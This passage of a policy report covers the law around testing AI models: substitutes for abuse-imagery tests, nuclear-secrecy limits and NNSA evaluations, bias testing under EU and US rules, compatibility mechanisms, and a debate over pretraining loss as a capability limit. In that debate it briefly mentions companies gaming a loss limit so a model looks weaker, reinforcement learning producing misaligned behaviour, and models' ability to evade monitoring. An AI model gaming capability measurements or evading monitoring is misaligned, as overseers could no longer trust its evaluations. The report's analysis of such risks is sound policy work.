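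The best evidence that a safety measure is reasonable would be a test showing that it works. For fake nude images of adults, a developer can run that test with volunteers who consent. Children can't consent, so for child sexual abuse material the developer depends on a "without right" defence in national criminal law. The EU ban leaves that defence in place but doesn't create it. A developer with testers in Paris and Munich has to check French and German law separately.

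Avoiding all tests also carries legal risk. Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) warn in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* that providing a model can expose developers, researchers and company representatives to legal risk from what its users generate. One of the paper's authors works for the Bavarian office that prosecutes cybercrime. A developer that can't lawfully test its model should therefore record the checks it did run, the misuse it found after release, and how quickly it responded.

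### Lawful substitutes and what they miss

Most companies have had to use other methods instead of direct tests, and AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* describes these methods as "indirect and imperfect".

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the training data | Known abuse images are absent | The model can't create new ones |
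| Testing related capabilities separately | The model lacks an ability it would need | What the model does when it has all the abilities |
| Testing the request filter alone | How many bad requests the filter stops | What the model does with the rest |
| Using an authorised outside tester | Whether the model produces illegal images in the test | Whether it still will after someone alters it |

Developers check training data by comparing files with a list of hashes, or digital fingerprints, of known abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation's list has more than three million. Removing these images is worth doing because each one records the abuse of a real child. But the list can't identify new images, and Tech Policy Press notes that cleaning the data may not stop a model from generating abuse images. A model can combine things it learned from separate, lawful pictures.

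That ability to combine also limits the second method. A developer can lawfully test whether a model makes sexual images of adults and, separately, whether it makes ordinary pictures of children. If the model can't do one of these, the danger is much lower. If it can do both, the developer knows that the risk is real but not whether the safeguards contain it.

For the third method, the developer switches off the image generator and tests only the filter that screens requests. The chance that a bad request leads to an illegal image is

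P(passes the filter) × P(model makes the image, given that it passes).

The test measures how many bad requests get past the filter, but not how many illegal images the model would then produce. If the filter misses one bad request in 1,000, then 1,000 out of a million reach the model, and the number of illegal images could be from zero to 1,000. Companies should take legal advice even on this test, since the law on attempts varies, and OpenAI has asked states to clarify it.

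An authorised tester could measure the second number too. But a British authorisation wouldn't protect an engineer in California who opened the resulting images, so the tester should keep the images in Britain and send back only scores and descriptions of the failures. Even a good score is limited evidence that an open model is safe, because anyone can retrain the model after release. AISI concludes that checks before release can't fully prevent misuse, and has published a protocol with the child safety organisation Thorn that also covers how companies host and monitor models.

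### Nuclear secrets and American law

Every signatory of the Code must assess nuclear weapons risks, so the duty to test is firmer here. But an American company can't simply hire weapons designers to write a test.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons secret unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to classify it. The rule can apply even to something a private citizen works out alone. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had assembled largely from public sources. The government dropped the case after others published similar material, so higher courts never decided what the rule covers.

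This law restricts a developer in three ways:

- **Testing.** The most informative questions, and the correct answers, are secret. Only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see them.
- **Holding results.** A model might put public facts together into an answer that counts as secret. The company would then have nuclear secrets on ordinary servers, possibly without anyone on its staff able to recognise them.
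- **Sending results abroad.** Passing secret information to a foreign regulator can be a serious crime. Export rules also cover some unclassified nuclear technology, and showing it to a foreign colleague in California can count as an export.

A company could therefore face legal trouble for testing too thoroughly. It can avoid this by letting the government run the test. Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. In such an arrangement, the company gives the agency access to a model, and experts with security clearances question it and judge the answers. The company receives only general scores and advice, which it uses to improve its safeguards.

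The agency can also put secret knowledge into a form that a company can use. NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that staff could read without security clearances, and the company used it to build a filter for nuclear questions. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the filter distinguished dangerous conversations from harmless ones with 96 percent accuracy in early tests.

The drawback is that almost nobody can check the agency's judgement. If NNSA reports that a model poses little risk, the company and the public have to trust that finding. An agency that wants to use the model itself may also have a reason to be lenient, so the people who test models should be separate from those who buy them.

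### How the Code makes room for national secrets

The Code makes two allowances for secrecy law. For classified material, Measure 3.2 accepts *proxy evaluations*, which test similar skills with harmless questions, such as unclassified problems in physics and engineering. Measure 7.7 lets a company remove information from its report to the AI Office when national security laws require it.

A proxy is only useful if its results track those of the real test. A model might do well at textbook physics and still lack the practical knowledge that makes a weapon work, or the reverse. The company can't measure this error, because it can't see the secret results. An agency with access to both tests could run them on the same ten models and publish only how closely the rankings agree. This would give the company strong evidence about whether to trust the proxy while revealing very little about weapons.

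The AI Office has to decide whether a company's assessment of nuclear risk is adequate, but the permitted redactions may remove the most important evidence. Where the law allows, a careful company would at least tell the Office which agency tested the model, when, and whether the company changed anything as a result.

### Changing the criminal law or changing the standard

The British exemption and the Code's carve-out both prevent a direct conflict, but only the exemption allows a test that nobody could lawfully run before. The exemption takes longer, because Parliament has to act and officials have to vet each tester. Authorised testers may also create abuse images that could leak or distress the staff who see them. AISI says the planned conditions will address both problems. A small number of testers, strict deletion rules and automatic scoring wherever possible would make these risks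 acceptable, given how many images offenders already produce.

A carve-out is quicker because the people who write a standard can add it without changing any criminal law. It works reasonably well for nuclear weapons because a government agency can lawfully run the real test. It would work badly for child abuse imagery in a country with no authorised testers. The Code could excuse every signatory from direct testing, and all of them would comply, but nobody would learn whether the safeguards work.

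American lawmakers should therefore follow Britain and pass a federal law that protects people who test models for abuse imagery, but only if they have permission in advance. For nuclear weapons tests, Europe could rely less on American assurances without asking Washington for any secrets. France has nuclear weapons and its own cleared experts, who could test models sold in the EU with their own questions and give the AI Office a verdict.

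## Testing for bias under European and American rules

To test a hiring tool for ethnic bias, a developer has to know each applicant's ethnic group, and European data protection law restricts that information. Laws on abuse images and nuclear secrets create a similar problem for testers, but here EU lawmakers have already written an exception that testers can use. European and American rules on what a developer should do with the results are harder to reconcile. EU law requires providers of high-risk systems to correct harmful bias, while American federal policy treats some corrections as ideological or as deceiving the customer.

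These rules have partly conflicting aims, but they don't conflict directly. One model can probably satisfy all of them if correcting for bias also makes it more accurate. If the correction makes the model less accurate, the developer has to tell its American customers so, and may need a separate setting for federal agencies.

### Who asks for bias testing

Article 10 of the AI Act places the strongest duty on providers of high-risk systems. According to the Digital Omnibus, they must have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. For hiring tools, this duty starts in December 2027, along with the other high-risk rules.

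The Code lists discriminatory bias among the model tendencies that can cause systemic risk. Signatories must therefore consider it when they look for risks, although it isn't one of the four risks they must always assess.

In the United States, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including privacy and fairness "with harmful bias managed". NIST advises developers to evaluate bias and document the results, and acknowledges that improving one characteristic can weaken another.

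NIST is revising this framework. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). No revised version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The instruction doesn't mention harmful bias, so NIST could delete a recommendation about workforce diversity and leave its advice on bias testing alone. But version 1.0 explains fairness partly in terms of "equity", so NIST could cut more than that. Until NIST publishes the revision, developers can keep using the existing advice.

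### The European exception for sensitive data

The GDPR bars companies from using "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Age and sex aren't on the list, so the supermarket chain could measure its age gap under the GDPR's ordinary rules. It would have had more trouble measuring gaps by ethnicity or disability.

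Explicit consent is one exception, but it works poorly in hiring. Applicants may feel unable to refuse, and consent is invalid unless it is freely given. Applicants who consent may also differ from those who refuse, which would distort the test.

Article 10(5) of the original Act therefore gave providers of high-risk systems an exception of their own. The Digital Omnibus moved it to a new Article 4a, which already applies, so providers can use it to prepare for the 2027 deadline. The final text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, allows the use of sensitive data only where "strictly necessary" for detecting and correcting bias. The provider must still follow the GDPR and meet six further conditions:

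1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't do the job.
2. The provider limits reuse of the data by technical means and protects it with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
3. Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data, and the provider documents their access.
4. No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
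5. The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data wouldn't have worked.

The Omnibus also extended the exception, on the same conditions, to companies that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The European Union gave the example of tools that score applications for public permits, which can shut some groups out of a service. The extension also helps signatories of the Code who want to study discriminatory bias, because Article 10(5) didn't cover developers of general-purpose models. It permits these companies to test for bias but doesn't require them to.

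EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the Omnibus "weakens or complicates" safeguards for sensitive data. Many more companies can now hold records of people's ethnicity or health, and each new collection could be stolen or misused. But the EU's data protection authorities had asked in January for a strict necessity test, a clear scope and robust safeguards, as National Law Review reported, and lawmakers kept the strict test. With that test in place, the extension seems justified, because companies need this data to measure and correct bias.

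The conditions still make testing difficult. A model that passes in March may fail after an update in June, but by then the company has deleted the data and must collect more to test it again. The ban on access by other parties also makes independent audits harder, and Article 4a doesn't specify whether an auditor under contract counts as another party. A cautious auditor could write the test, have the company run it, and receive only the totals, but would then have to trust the company's data.

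### A screening tool that rejects one group more often

Larch, an invented company, sells a language model that reads job applications and decides which ones a recruiter sees. It has customers in Germany and Colorado and hopes to sell to an American federal agency. Larch tests the model on 10,000 past applications and compares the model's decisions with those of managers who read all of them. Group A is the ethnic majority and group B is an ethnic minority.

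Version 1 gives weight to years of local work experience, which applicants in group B tend to have less of. Larch trains version 2 to ignore it.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: qualified people rejected | 400 of 4,000 (10%) | 480 of 4,000 (12%) |
| Group A: unqualified people passed | 400 of 4,000 (10%) | 480 of 4,000 (12%) |
| Group B: qualified people rejected | 200 of 800 (25%) | 96 of 800 (12%) |
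| Group B: unqualified people passed | 60 of 1,200 (5%) | 180 of 1,200 (15%) |
| Correct decisions | 8,940 of 10,000 (89.4%) | 8,764 of 10,000 (87.6%) |

Version 2 rejects qualified people from both groups equally often, but it makes 176 more mistakes overall. It wrongly rejects 104 fewer people in group B and 80 more in group A.

It also creates a gap in a different measure, the share of people who passed who are qualified. Under version 1, that share was about 90 percent in both groups. Under version 2, it is 88 percent in group A and 80 percent in group B. A recruiter who notices this may start to distrust applicants from group B.

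Larch can't equalise everything. Let p be the share of a group that is qualified, r the share of qualified people the model rejects, and v the share of those it passes who are qualified. The share of unqualified people it passes is then

p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − r).

The value of p is 0.5 in group A and 0.4 in group B. If Larch held r at 12 percent and v at 88 percent in both groups, the model would have to pass 12 percent of the unqualified people in group A and 8 percent in group B. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova used this formula in 2017 to prove that an imperfect model can't equalise all three rates when the groups differ in p.

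The AI Act doesn't specify which measure matters most, so somebody else has to choose. A planned European standard on managing bias, prEN 18283, may help, but Nannini and colleagues described it in April as a working draft. For a hiring tool, the rate of wrongful rejection is a sensible first choice because it shows how the tool treats people who deserved a chance.

### How much sensitive data the test needs

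Under Article 4a, Larch must first consider tests that don't use sensitive data. It could submit the same application twice, once with a name typical of each group. This would show whether the model reacts to names, but not whether it undervalues work done abroad, so Larch would have a good reason to use real data.

It still wouldn't need everyone's ethnicity. With 100 qualified people from each group, the standard error of the gap between 10 and 25 percent is

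√(0.10 × 0.90/100 + 0.25 × 0.75/100) ≈ 0.05,

or about 5 percentage points. The 15-point gap is nearly three times as large, so a small sample would probably reveal it. Larch needs more people to show that a correction worked. If the true rate were 12 percent in both groups, it would take about 500 qualified people from each to put the gap within 4 points either way with 95 percent confidence. A company that does this calculation before collecting anything will find it much easier to defend the data as strictly necessary.

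### Other ways to correct the gap

Larch could have kept version 1 and lowered the pass mark for group B alone, which would have been simple but almost certainly unlawful. Since 1991, American federal law has prohibited employers from using different cut-off scores for different races in employment tests. In the EU, the lower mark would probably count as direct discrimination. Larch's customers would also need to know every new applicant's ethnicity, which goes well beyond testing for bias.

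Larch may have a better option, depending on why the gap exists. If the model undervalues foreign experience because its training data included few foreign employers, Larch could add examples from those employers and keep using experience as a factor. If this version 3 wrongly rejects only 96 qualified people in group B and otherwise matches version 1, the gap falls from 15 points to 2 and overall accuracy rises to 90.4 percent. The federal government would have little reason to object to such a correction, so developers should look for one before they give up any accuracy.

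### The federal neutrality rules

The federal objection to bias correction began with a real failure in February 2024, when Google's Gemini drew some historical figures as the wrong race because Google had tuned it to show a range of people. The July 2025 order on "woke AI" cites images of this kind as evidence that developers were sacrificing accuracy for DEI.

The order applies only to large language models that federal agencies buy. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a procurement memo from the White House budget office, sets out the order's two principles. A model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty, and it must be a neutral, nonpartisan tool. Agencies must include both principles in new solicitations and orders, as the Department of Energy (2026) explained to its buyers. Vendors must also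 measure and disclose their models' political bias, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*.

A law firm's briefing, Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), warns that a vendor that breaks the new clauses risks losing the contract. GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* reports an exception that lets developers build in ideological judgments if the user prompts for them or can readily see them.

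It is unclear whether version 2 would break the neutrality rule. An agency could argue that Larch gave up accuracy to equalise results between ethnic groups, which is close to what the order criticises. Larch could answer that it reduced a specific kind of mistake and that a wrongful rejection rate isn't a political opinion. Larch has the better argument, but the agency could still decide not to buy version 2.

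### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal

The December 2025 order on state AI laws applies similar reasoning to private sales. It directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law displaces state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". The FTC published a proposed statement on 1 July 2026 and took comments until 31 July. It doesn't seem to have issued a final version by early December.

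In its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC reasons that customers expect accurate output, so a company may deceive them if it steers a model towards some other aim. The agency does not accept compliance with a state law as an excuse. Its examples include building in "equity" goals without telling users, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. PPC Land reported that the FTC also argues that laws against "algorithmic discrimination" could push developers to distort accurate results to avoid liability for uneven outcomes.

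A company may avoid the problem by being open about its aims. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the disclosure must be prominent enough to change what customers expect, so fine print is not enough. Larch would have to state near the top of its sales page that version 2 gets 12.4 percent of decisions wrong, compared with 10.6 percent for version 1, in exchange for equal rates of wrongful rejection.

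Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. The think tank TechFreedom (2026) pointed out before the proposal appeared that no FTC consumer protection case about AI seems to have produced a decision on the merits. The FTC therefore has no settled law on the subject to summarise.

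The most useful objection for a developer comes from the International Center for Law & Economics, which says it knows of no state AI law that a company cannot obey while also obeying the FTC Act. The FTC's allowance for disclosure supports this. If a company may change its output as long as it tells customers, it can obey both laws unless a state forbids the disclosure.

### Colorado's rewritten law

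The FTC named Colorado's revised law in its proposal, but Colorado had already removed the duty that best fitted the FTC's theory. The state's 2024 act would have required companies to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. xAI sued in April 2026, arguing that the act forced developers to build the state's viewpoint into their products, and the Justice Department intervened on xAI's side. On 27 April, a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement with the state's agreement, according to LexBlog.

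On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. It drops the affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The new law deals mainly with what companies tell people. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) explains that an employer must give notice when it uses such a tool for an important decision. After turning someone down, it must explain the tool's role. The applicant can ask to correct inaccurate personal data, but not scores, predictions or opinions. Someone in group B could therefore fix a wrong employment date, but couldn't use this right to challenge the low value the model gave to a job abroad.

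The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, if the state's attorney general finishes the necessary rules by then. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complains that final rules will arrive only shortly before that date. The attorney general has promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw notes that the promise isn't binding.

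xAI's lawsuit could also cause a delay. It was still going in October, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. But xAI aimed its complaint at the old act, and a claim about compelled viewpoints looks weaker against a law that mostly requires notices and explanations.

| Text | Testing for ethnic bias | Selling version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Requires it for hiring tools, and permits sensitive data on conditions | Permits it, and requires some correction if the gap is likely to lead to unlawful discrimination |
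| The Code | Requires signatories to consider bias in their most advanced models | No specific rule for hiring tools |
| NIST framework | Recommends it | Leaves the trade-off to the developer |
| July 2025 order | Doesn't forbid it | May bar a federal purchase if the correction counts as ideological |
| FTC's proposal | Doesn't forbid it | Permits it with prominent disclosure |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | No general duty to prevent discrimination | Permits it, with notice and explanations |

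### One model or separate settings

Supporters of the federal approach can reasonably say that version 2 shifts harm from one group to another. The 80 extra people rejected in group A did nothing to deserve it, and a customer who paid for the most accurate tool should know that it got a less accurate one. The government, like any customer, may also choose what it buys.

Supporters of the European approach can reply that an average doesn't show which group the errors affect. Version 1 is more accurate overall, but it rejects a quarter of the qualified people in group B. Those applicants never see the sales page, so telling the employer about the trade-off doesn't help them.

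Larch's measure of accuracy also relies on human judgement. It counts a decision as correct if it matches a manager's, and managers can be biased too. Version 2 passes 120 more people in group B whom managers called unqualified. If the managers were wrong about more than 88 of them, and right about everyone else, version 2 would be the more accurate model. Historical pictures are different because what the person looked like is a matter of fact. The federal principles work best for questions with a known answer and much less well for predictions about people.

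Larch could serve both markets by showing the weight on local experience as a switch, fixing it at "off" in Europe and letting American customers choose. A visible switch fits the exception in the federal neutrality rule and makes disclosure easier. But Larch would have to test both settings, and an applicant's chances would depend on which one the employer preferred.

American employers who chose version 1 would also take a legal risk. It passes 50 percent of group A but only 33 percent of group B, so the ratio between the groups is 0.66, compared with 0.88 for version 2. In 1978, federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of unfair impact. An executive order can't repeal the civil rights statute that lets applicants sue over such effects. That statute also covers federal agencies as employers, so an agency that insisted on version 1 in the name of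 neutrality could have to defend it in court.

Larch should offer version 3 everywhere because it reduces the gap and makes fewer mistakes. If it can't build version 3, it should sell version 2 in Europe, publish the error rates for both groups, and ask the federal agency to choose a setting in writing.

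## How standards bodies and lawmakers make their rules compatible

Like any developer that sells in both markets, Larch had to work out for itself how European and American rules on bias fit together. Standards bodies and lawmakers can do some of this work by publishing tables that match one set of rules to another, accepting compliance with another body's rules, running joint tests, or replacing several rules with one.

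The stronger mechanisms save more work, but they make safety depend more on whichever rule remains. Recognising another body's rule works best when that rule has to be at least as strict as the one it replaces, a condition that California and Illinois have written into law. None of these mechanisms does much to resolve a conflict between aims. A table can match the Code's duty to give evaluators access with its duty to protect the weights, but it doesn't show how much of one to give up for the other.

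### Crosswalks and control registers

A *crosswalk* is a table that matches the requirements of one standard to those of another. NIST has published several for its AI Risk Management Framework. A company that follows one framework can use a crosswalk to see which parts of another it has probably covered.

Matching n standards in pairs takes n(n − 1)/2 crosswalks, so a developer subject to eight standards would need 28. Dhiman instead proposes a single control register for ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the AI Act. The register lists what the company does and links each practice to every requirement it helps to meet and to the supporting evidence. The company then has to map each new standard only to the register.

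One of Dhiman's examples is a hospital tool that sorts scans so that radiologists see the urgent ones first. An entry in the register might state that a radiologist makes the final decision. That entry links to the AI Act's article on human oversight, ISO's controls and NIST's advice, and one design document serves as evidence for all three. But Dhiman would keep the three risk ratings separate. The tool stays high-risk under EU law even if the hospital's own measurements show little danger, and an average of the ratings would hide that.

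A register saves a company from collecting the same evidence three times, but it doesn't change the company's duties. Many of the matches are only partial. For instance, a company-wide policy on data quality doesn't show that the training data for a particular tool meets Article 10. Someone also has to update the register whenever a text changes, as when the EU moved its high-risk deadlines this year. Dhiman hasn't yet tried the register on a real company's systems, so nobody knows how much work it would save.

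### Clauses that let one text rely on another

Lawmakers and drafters can also write compatibility into the rules themselves. A recital in the Code's safety and security chapter lets signatories rely on international standards to the extent that those standards cover the chapter's provisions. A company could therefore reuse its ISO/IEC 42001 procedures for assigning responsibility for risk, but not for capability tiers or safety margins, because that standard has neither.

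American states use a looser clause. Illinois's SB 315 requires a large developer's framework to describe the company's approach to incorporating national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. The clause doesn't name a standard, so two companies could choose different ones and both comply.

Clauses like these keep a law short, and legislators don't have to amend it each time engineers improve a test. But legislators also give some of their power to whoever writes the standard, which may be a committee of company employees whom voters can't remove.

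### Presumptions and deemed compliance

Some laws go further and give companies a legal defence if they follow another body's standard. Colorado's 2024 act would have given an affirmative defence (one that the defendant has to prove) to companies that followed the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001, but the state replaced the act before it took effect. Texas has a similar defence in its AI law, which has been in force since January 2026. A company that finds its own violation through an internal review can escape liability if it substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework.

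The Texas law refers to the *most recent version* of the profile, which accompanies the NIST framework and lists more than 200 suggested actions. If NIST cut half of those actions, the Texas defence would become easier to qualify for without a vote by the Texas legislature. The Trump administration has already ordered changes to the main framework, so cuts to the profile are a real possibility.

*Deemed compliance* is stronger than a defence, because meeting one regime's requirement counts as meeting another's. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act contains an example. Suppose Larch sells its screening tool as software that customers install. The tool is then both a product under the Cyber Resilience Act and a high-risk system under the AI Act, and both laws require it to be secure. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act treats the tool as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement if:

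1. the product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's own security requirements;
2. Larch's procedures for handling flaws meet them too;
3. Larch's declaration of conformity shows that the product reaches the level of protection the AI Act demands.

Because of the third condition, Larch still has to deal with attacks that ordinary software security doesn't cover, such as poisoning a model's training data. Larch avoids a second set of paperwork but saves very little engineering work. The bridge also leaves out accuracy and robustness, which the AI Act covers in the same article as cybersecurity.

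The Cyber Resilience Act's main duties start on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's high-risk rules begin to apply to hiring tools. Separate programmes are writing the detailed standards for the two laws. According to Nannini and colleagues, one group is drafting 17 standards for products such as browsers and routers, while another is still working on the AI Act's cybersecurity standard.

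California and Illinois apply the same idea to federal rules.

| | California, SB 53 | Illinois, SB 315 | Illinois, SB 3444 (not passed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can stand in for the state's rule | A federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state designates | The same, if it also requires independent audits | The EU's Code, a federal testing agreement or another state's similar framework |
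| How strict it must be | Substantially equivalent or stricter | Substantially equivalent or stricter | "Substantially similar", for another state's framework only |
| What the developer gains | Compliance with the incident-reporting section | Compliance with the matching parts of the act | Protection from liability for mass harm |
| If the developer breaks the substitute rule | It violates California law | It violates Illinois law | The bill sets no penalty for breaking the Code |

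California's emergency office may designate federal rules only for incident reporting, and must withdraw the designation if the rules become too weak (text at CounselStack). Illinois directs its agency to designate rules that qualify, and its provision covers more duties. But any federal rule will struggle to meet Illinois's audit condition, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies as the main difference from California and New York. Congress hasn't passed a law on frontier models, so neither state has much to designate yet.

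A developer that opts in also takes on a new risk, as Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains in its briefing on the Illinois act. Suppose California designates federal guidance with a ten-day reporting deadline, and a developer declares that it will follow the guidance but reports an incident on day 12. The developer has broken California law, even though it reported within the state's own 15-day limit. This seems fair, since the developer chose the federal rule, but it also means that voluntary guidance can become binding on a developer that opts in.

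### An Illinois bill that would have accepted a promise

SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have let a developer with a broadly similar safety protocol satisfy Illinois by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice. That is less than the compliance with EU rules that the bill supposedly required. The developer's protection would not have depended on keeping the agreement, and signatories of the Code can withdraw at any time.

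The alternative was an agreement to let a federal agency access and evaluate the developer's models, but no model would have to pass.

In return, the developer would have been liable for "critical harms" only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly, so a merely careless developer would have been protected. Critical harms meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. This is a poor use of deemed compliance. The Code's drafters wrote it to reduce risk, and it doesn't address who should pay the victims when a company has been careless, so signing it shouldn't settle that question in Illinois.

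The Illinois Senate sent SB 3444 back to a committee on 22 May 2026, according to the bill's official history (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Six weeks later, the state enacted SB 315, which includes audits.

### Joint testing by national institutes

Governments can also share evidence while keeping their own laws. The United States, Britain, the EU and seven other countries launched a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. For a joint test, members agree on the questions, model settings and scoring, then run the test separately and compare results. In a 2025 exercise, they tested two open models in ten languages and had both people and another AI model grade the answers. The human and AI graders sometimes disagreed, which is useful for regulators to know before they rely on automatic grading.

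Joint tests help most when governments disagree about facts. When British and American testers jointly compared leading American models with open ones on software exploits, neither government had reason to suspect the other of using easier tasks. Joint tests also let developers give testers access to their models once instead of several times.

But sharing a test gives up some independence. Suppose two institutes each have a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their tests are independent, the chance that both miss it is

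0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04,

or 4 percent. If they share one flawed test, it is 20 percent. Institutes should therefore agree on how to report results but keep some private tests of their own. No government has to accept a joint result either, and two governments can read the same score and still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable.

### The dispute over a common yardstick

Safety limits would be easier to compare if all companies measured capability the same way. The Code requires measurable tiers but lets each company define them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed a shared measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November.

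The proposed measure, *perplexity*, shows how well a model predicts text. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gives probability p_i to the token that actually comes next, its average loss over N tokens is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p_i,

and its perplexity is e^L. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of about 2, which means the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Developers measure this after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text.

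Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. According to the post, "further transformative capabilities" are expected at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's leaders backed the idea on 30 November. But Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't specify the first limit, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

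The one real advantage of loss is that it has kept tracking progress while many benchmarks have become too easy. It also shows how quickly models could reach a limit. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Moving from 0.70 to 0.68 would take 11 months at the old pace but less than seven weeks at the new one, which would leave little time to negotiate the next limit.

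Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the details:

- **It misses reinforcement learning.** In this second stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 and yet scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
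- **It is easy to game.** A company could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the finished model is just as capable.
- **It rewards a riskier method.** Companies that can't do more pretraining would do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this stage, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

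*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes a related worry of Anthropic's, that companies held at a limit could use the time to find better ways to train models.

Comparing companies by loss per token has a more basic problem. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one company splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, their losses per token are 0.69 and 0.50, and the second model looks far more advanced.

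Dividing by the number of characters instead would easily solve that problem. The companies would also need to use the same text. OpenAI measured its models on its own private code, which its competitors can't see, and if it published the code, they could train on it. An independent tester could keep a collection of text secret and run every model on it.

Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than it first appears. Kaplan's evidence about reinforcement learning seems decisive against using loss alone, but Pachocki didn't propose that, and Kaplan would keep loss as one measure alongside the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. A sensible limit would apply as soon as *any* of these measures crossed its threshold, so that a company couldn't avoid the limit by making a model look weaker on one measure. This would sometimes stop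 a model that turned out to be harmless, but that is acceptable if the limit is meant to give people time to check.

### One national rule in place of many

Congress could end most of the duplication among American states' rules by passing one law that preempts them. Such a law can be a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which doesn't. Federal health privacy rules, for example, are a floor, so states may protect patients' records more strictly.

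The first serious attempt to override state AI laws came in May 2025, when the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many of them, without a federal safety law to replace them. The Senate removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1. A 2026 House draft sought a single national rule, but state laws remain in force until Congress enacts a law that overrides them. The White House's joint commitment of September 2026 isn't law either, so it can't displace a state's rules.

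In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic wrote. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators wouldn't need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic admitted that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

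The test for blocking a model is the most worrying part, because by the time a government can prove to a judge that a catastrophe is imminent, it may be too late to prevent it. If the same law removed state rules that apply earlier, developers would have fewer duties than they have now. A company that helps write the single national rule gains more than it would from shaping one state's law, so outsiders should examine its draft especially carefully.

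States have nearly created a national rule by copying one another's laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as a de facto national standard, since developers offer the same models everywhere. The Daily Herald reported that before signing the Illinois bill, Governor JB Pritzker said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had so far been unwilling to.

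### What happened to security certificates

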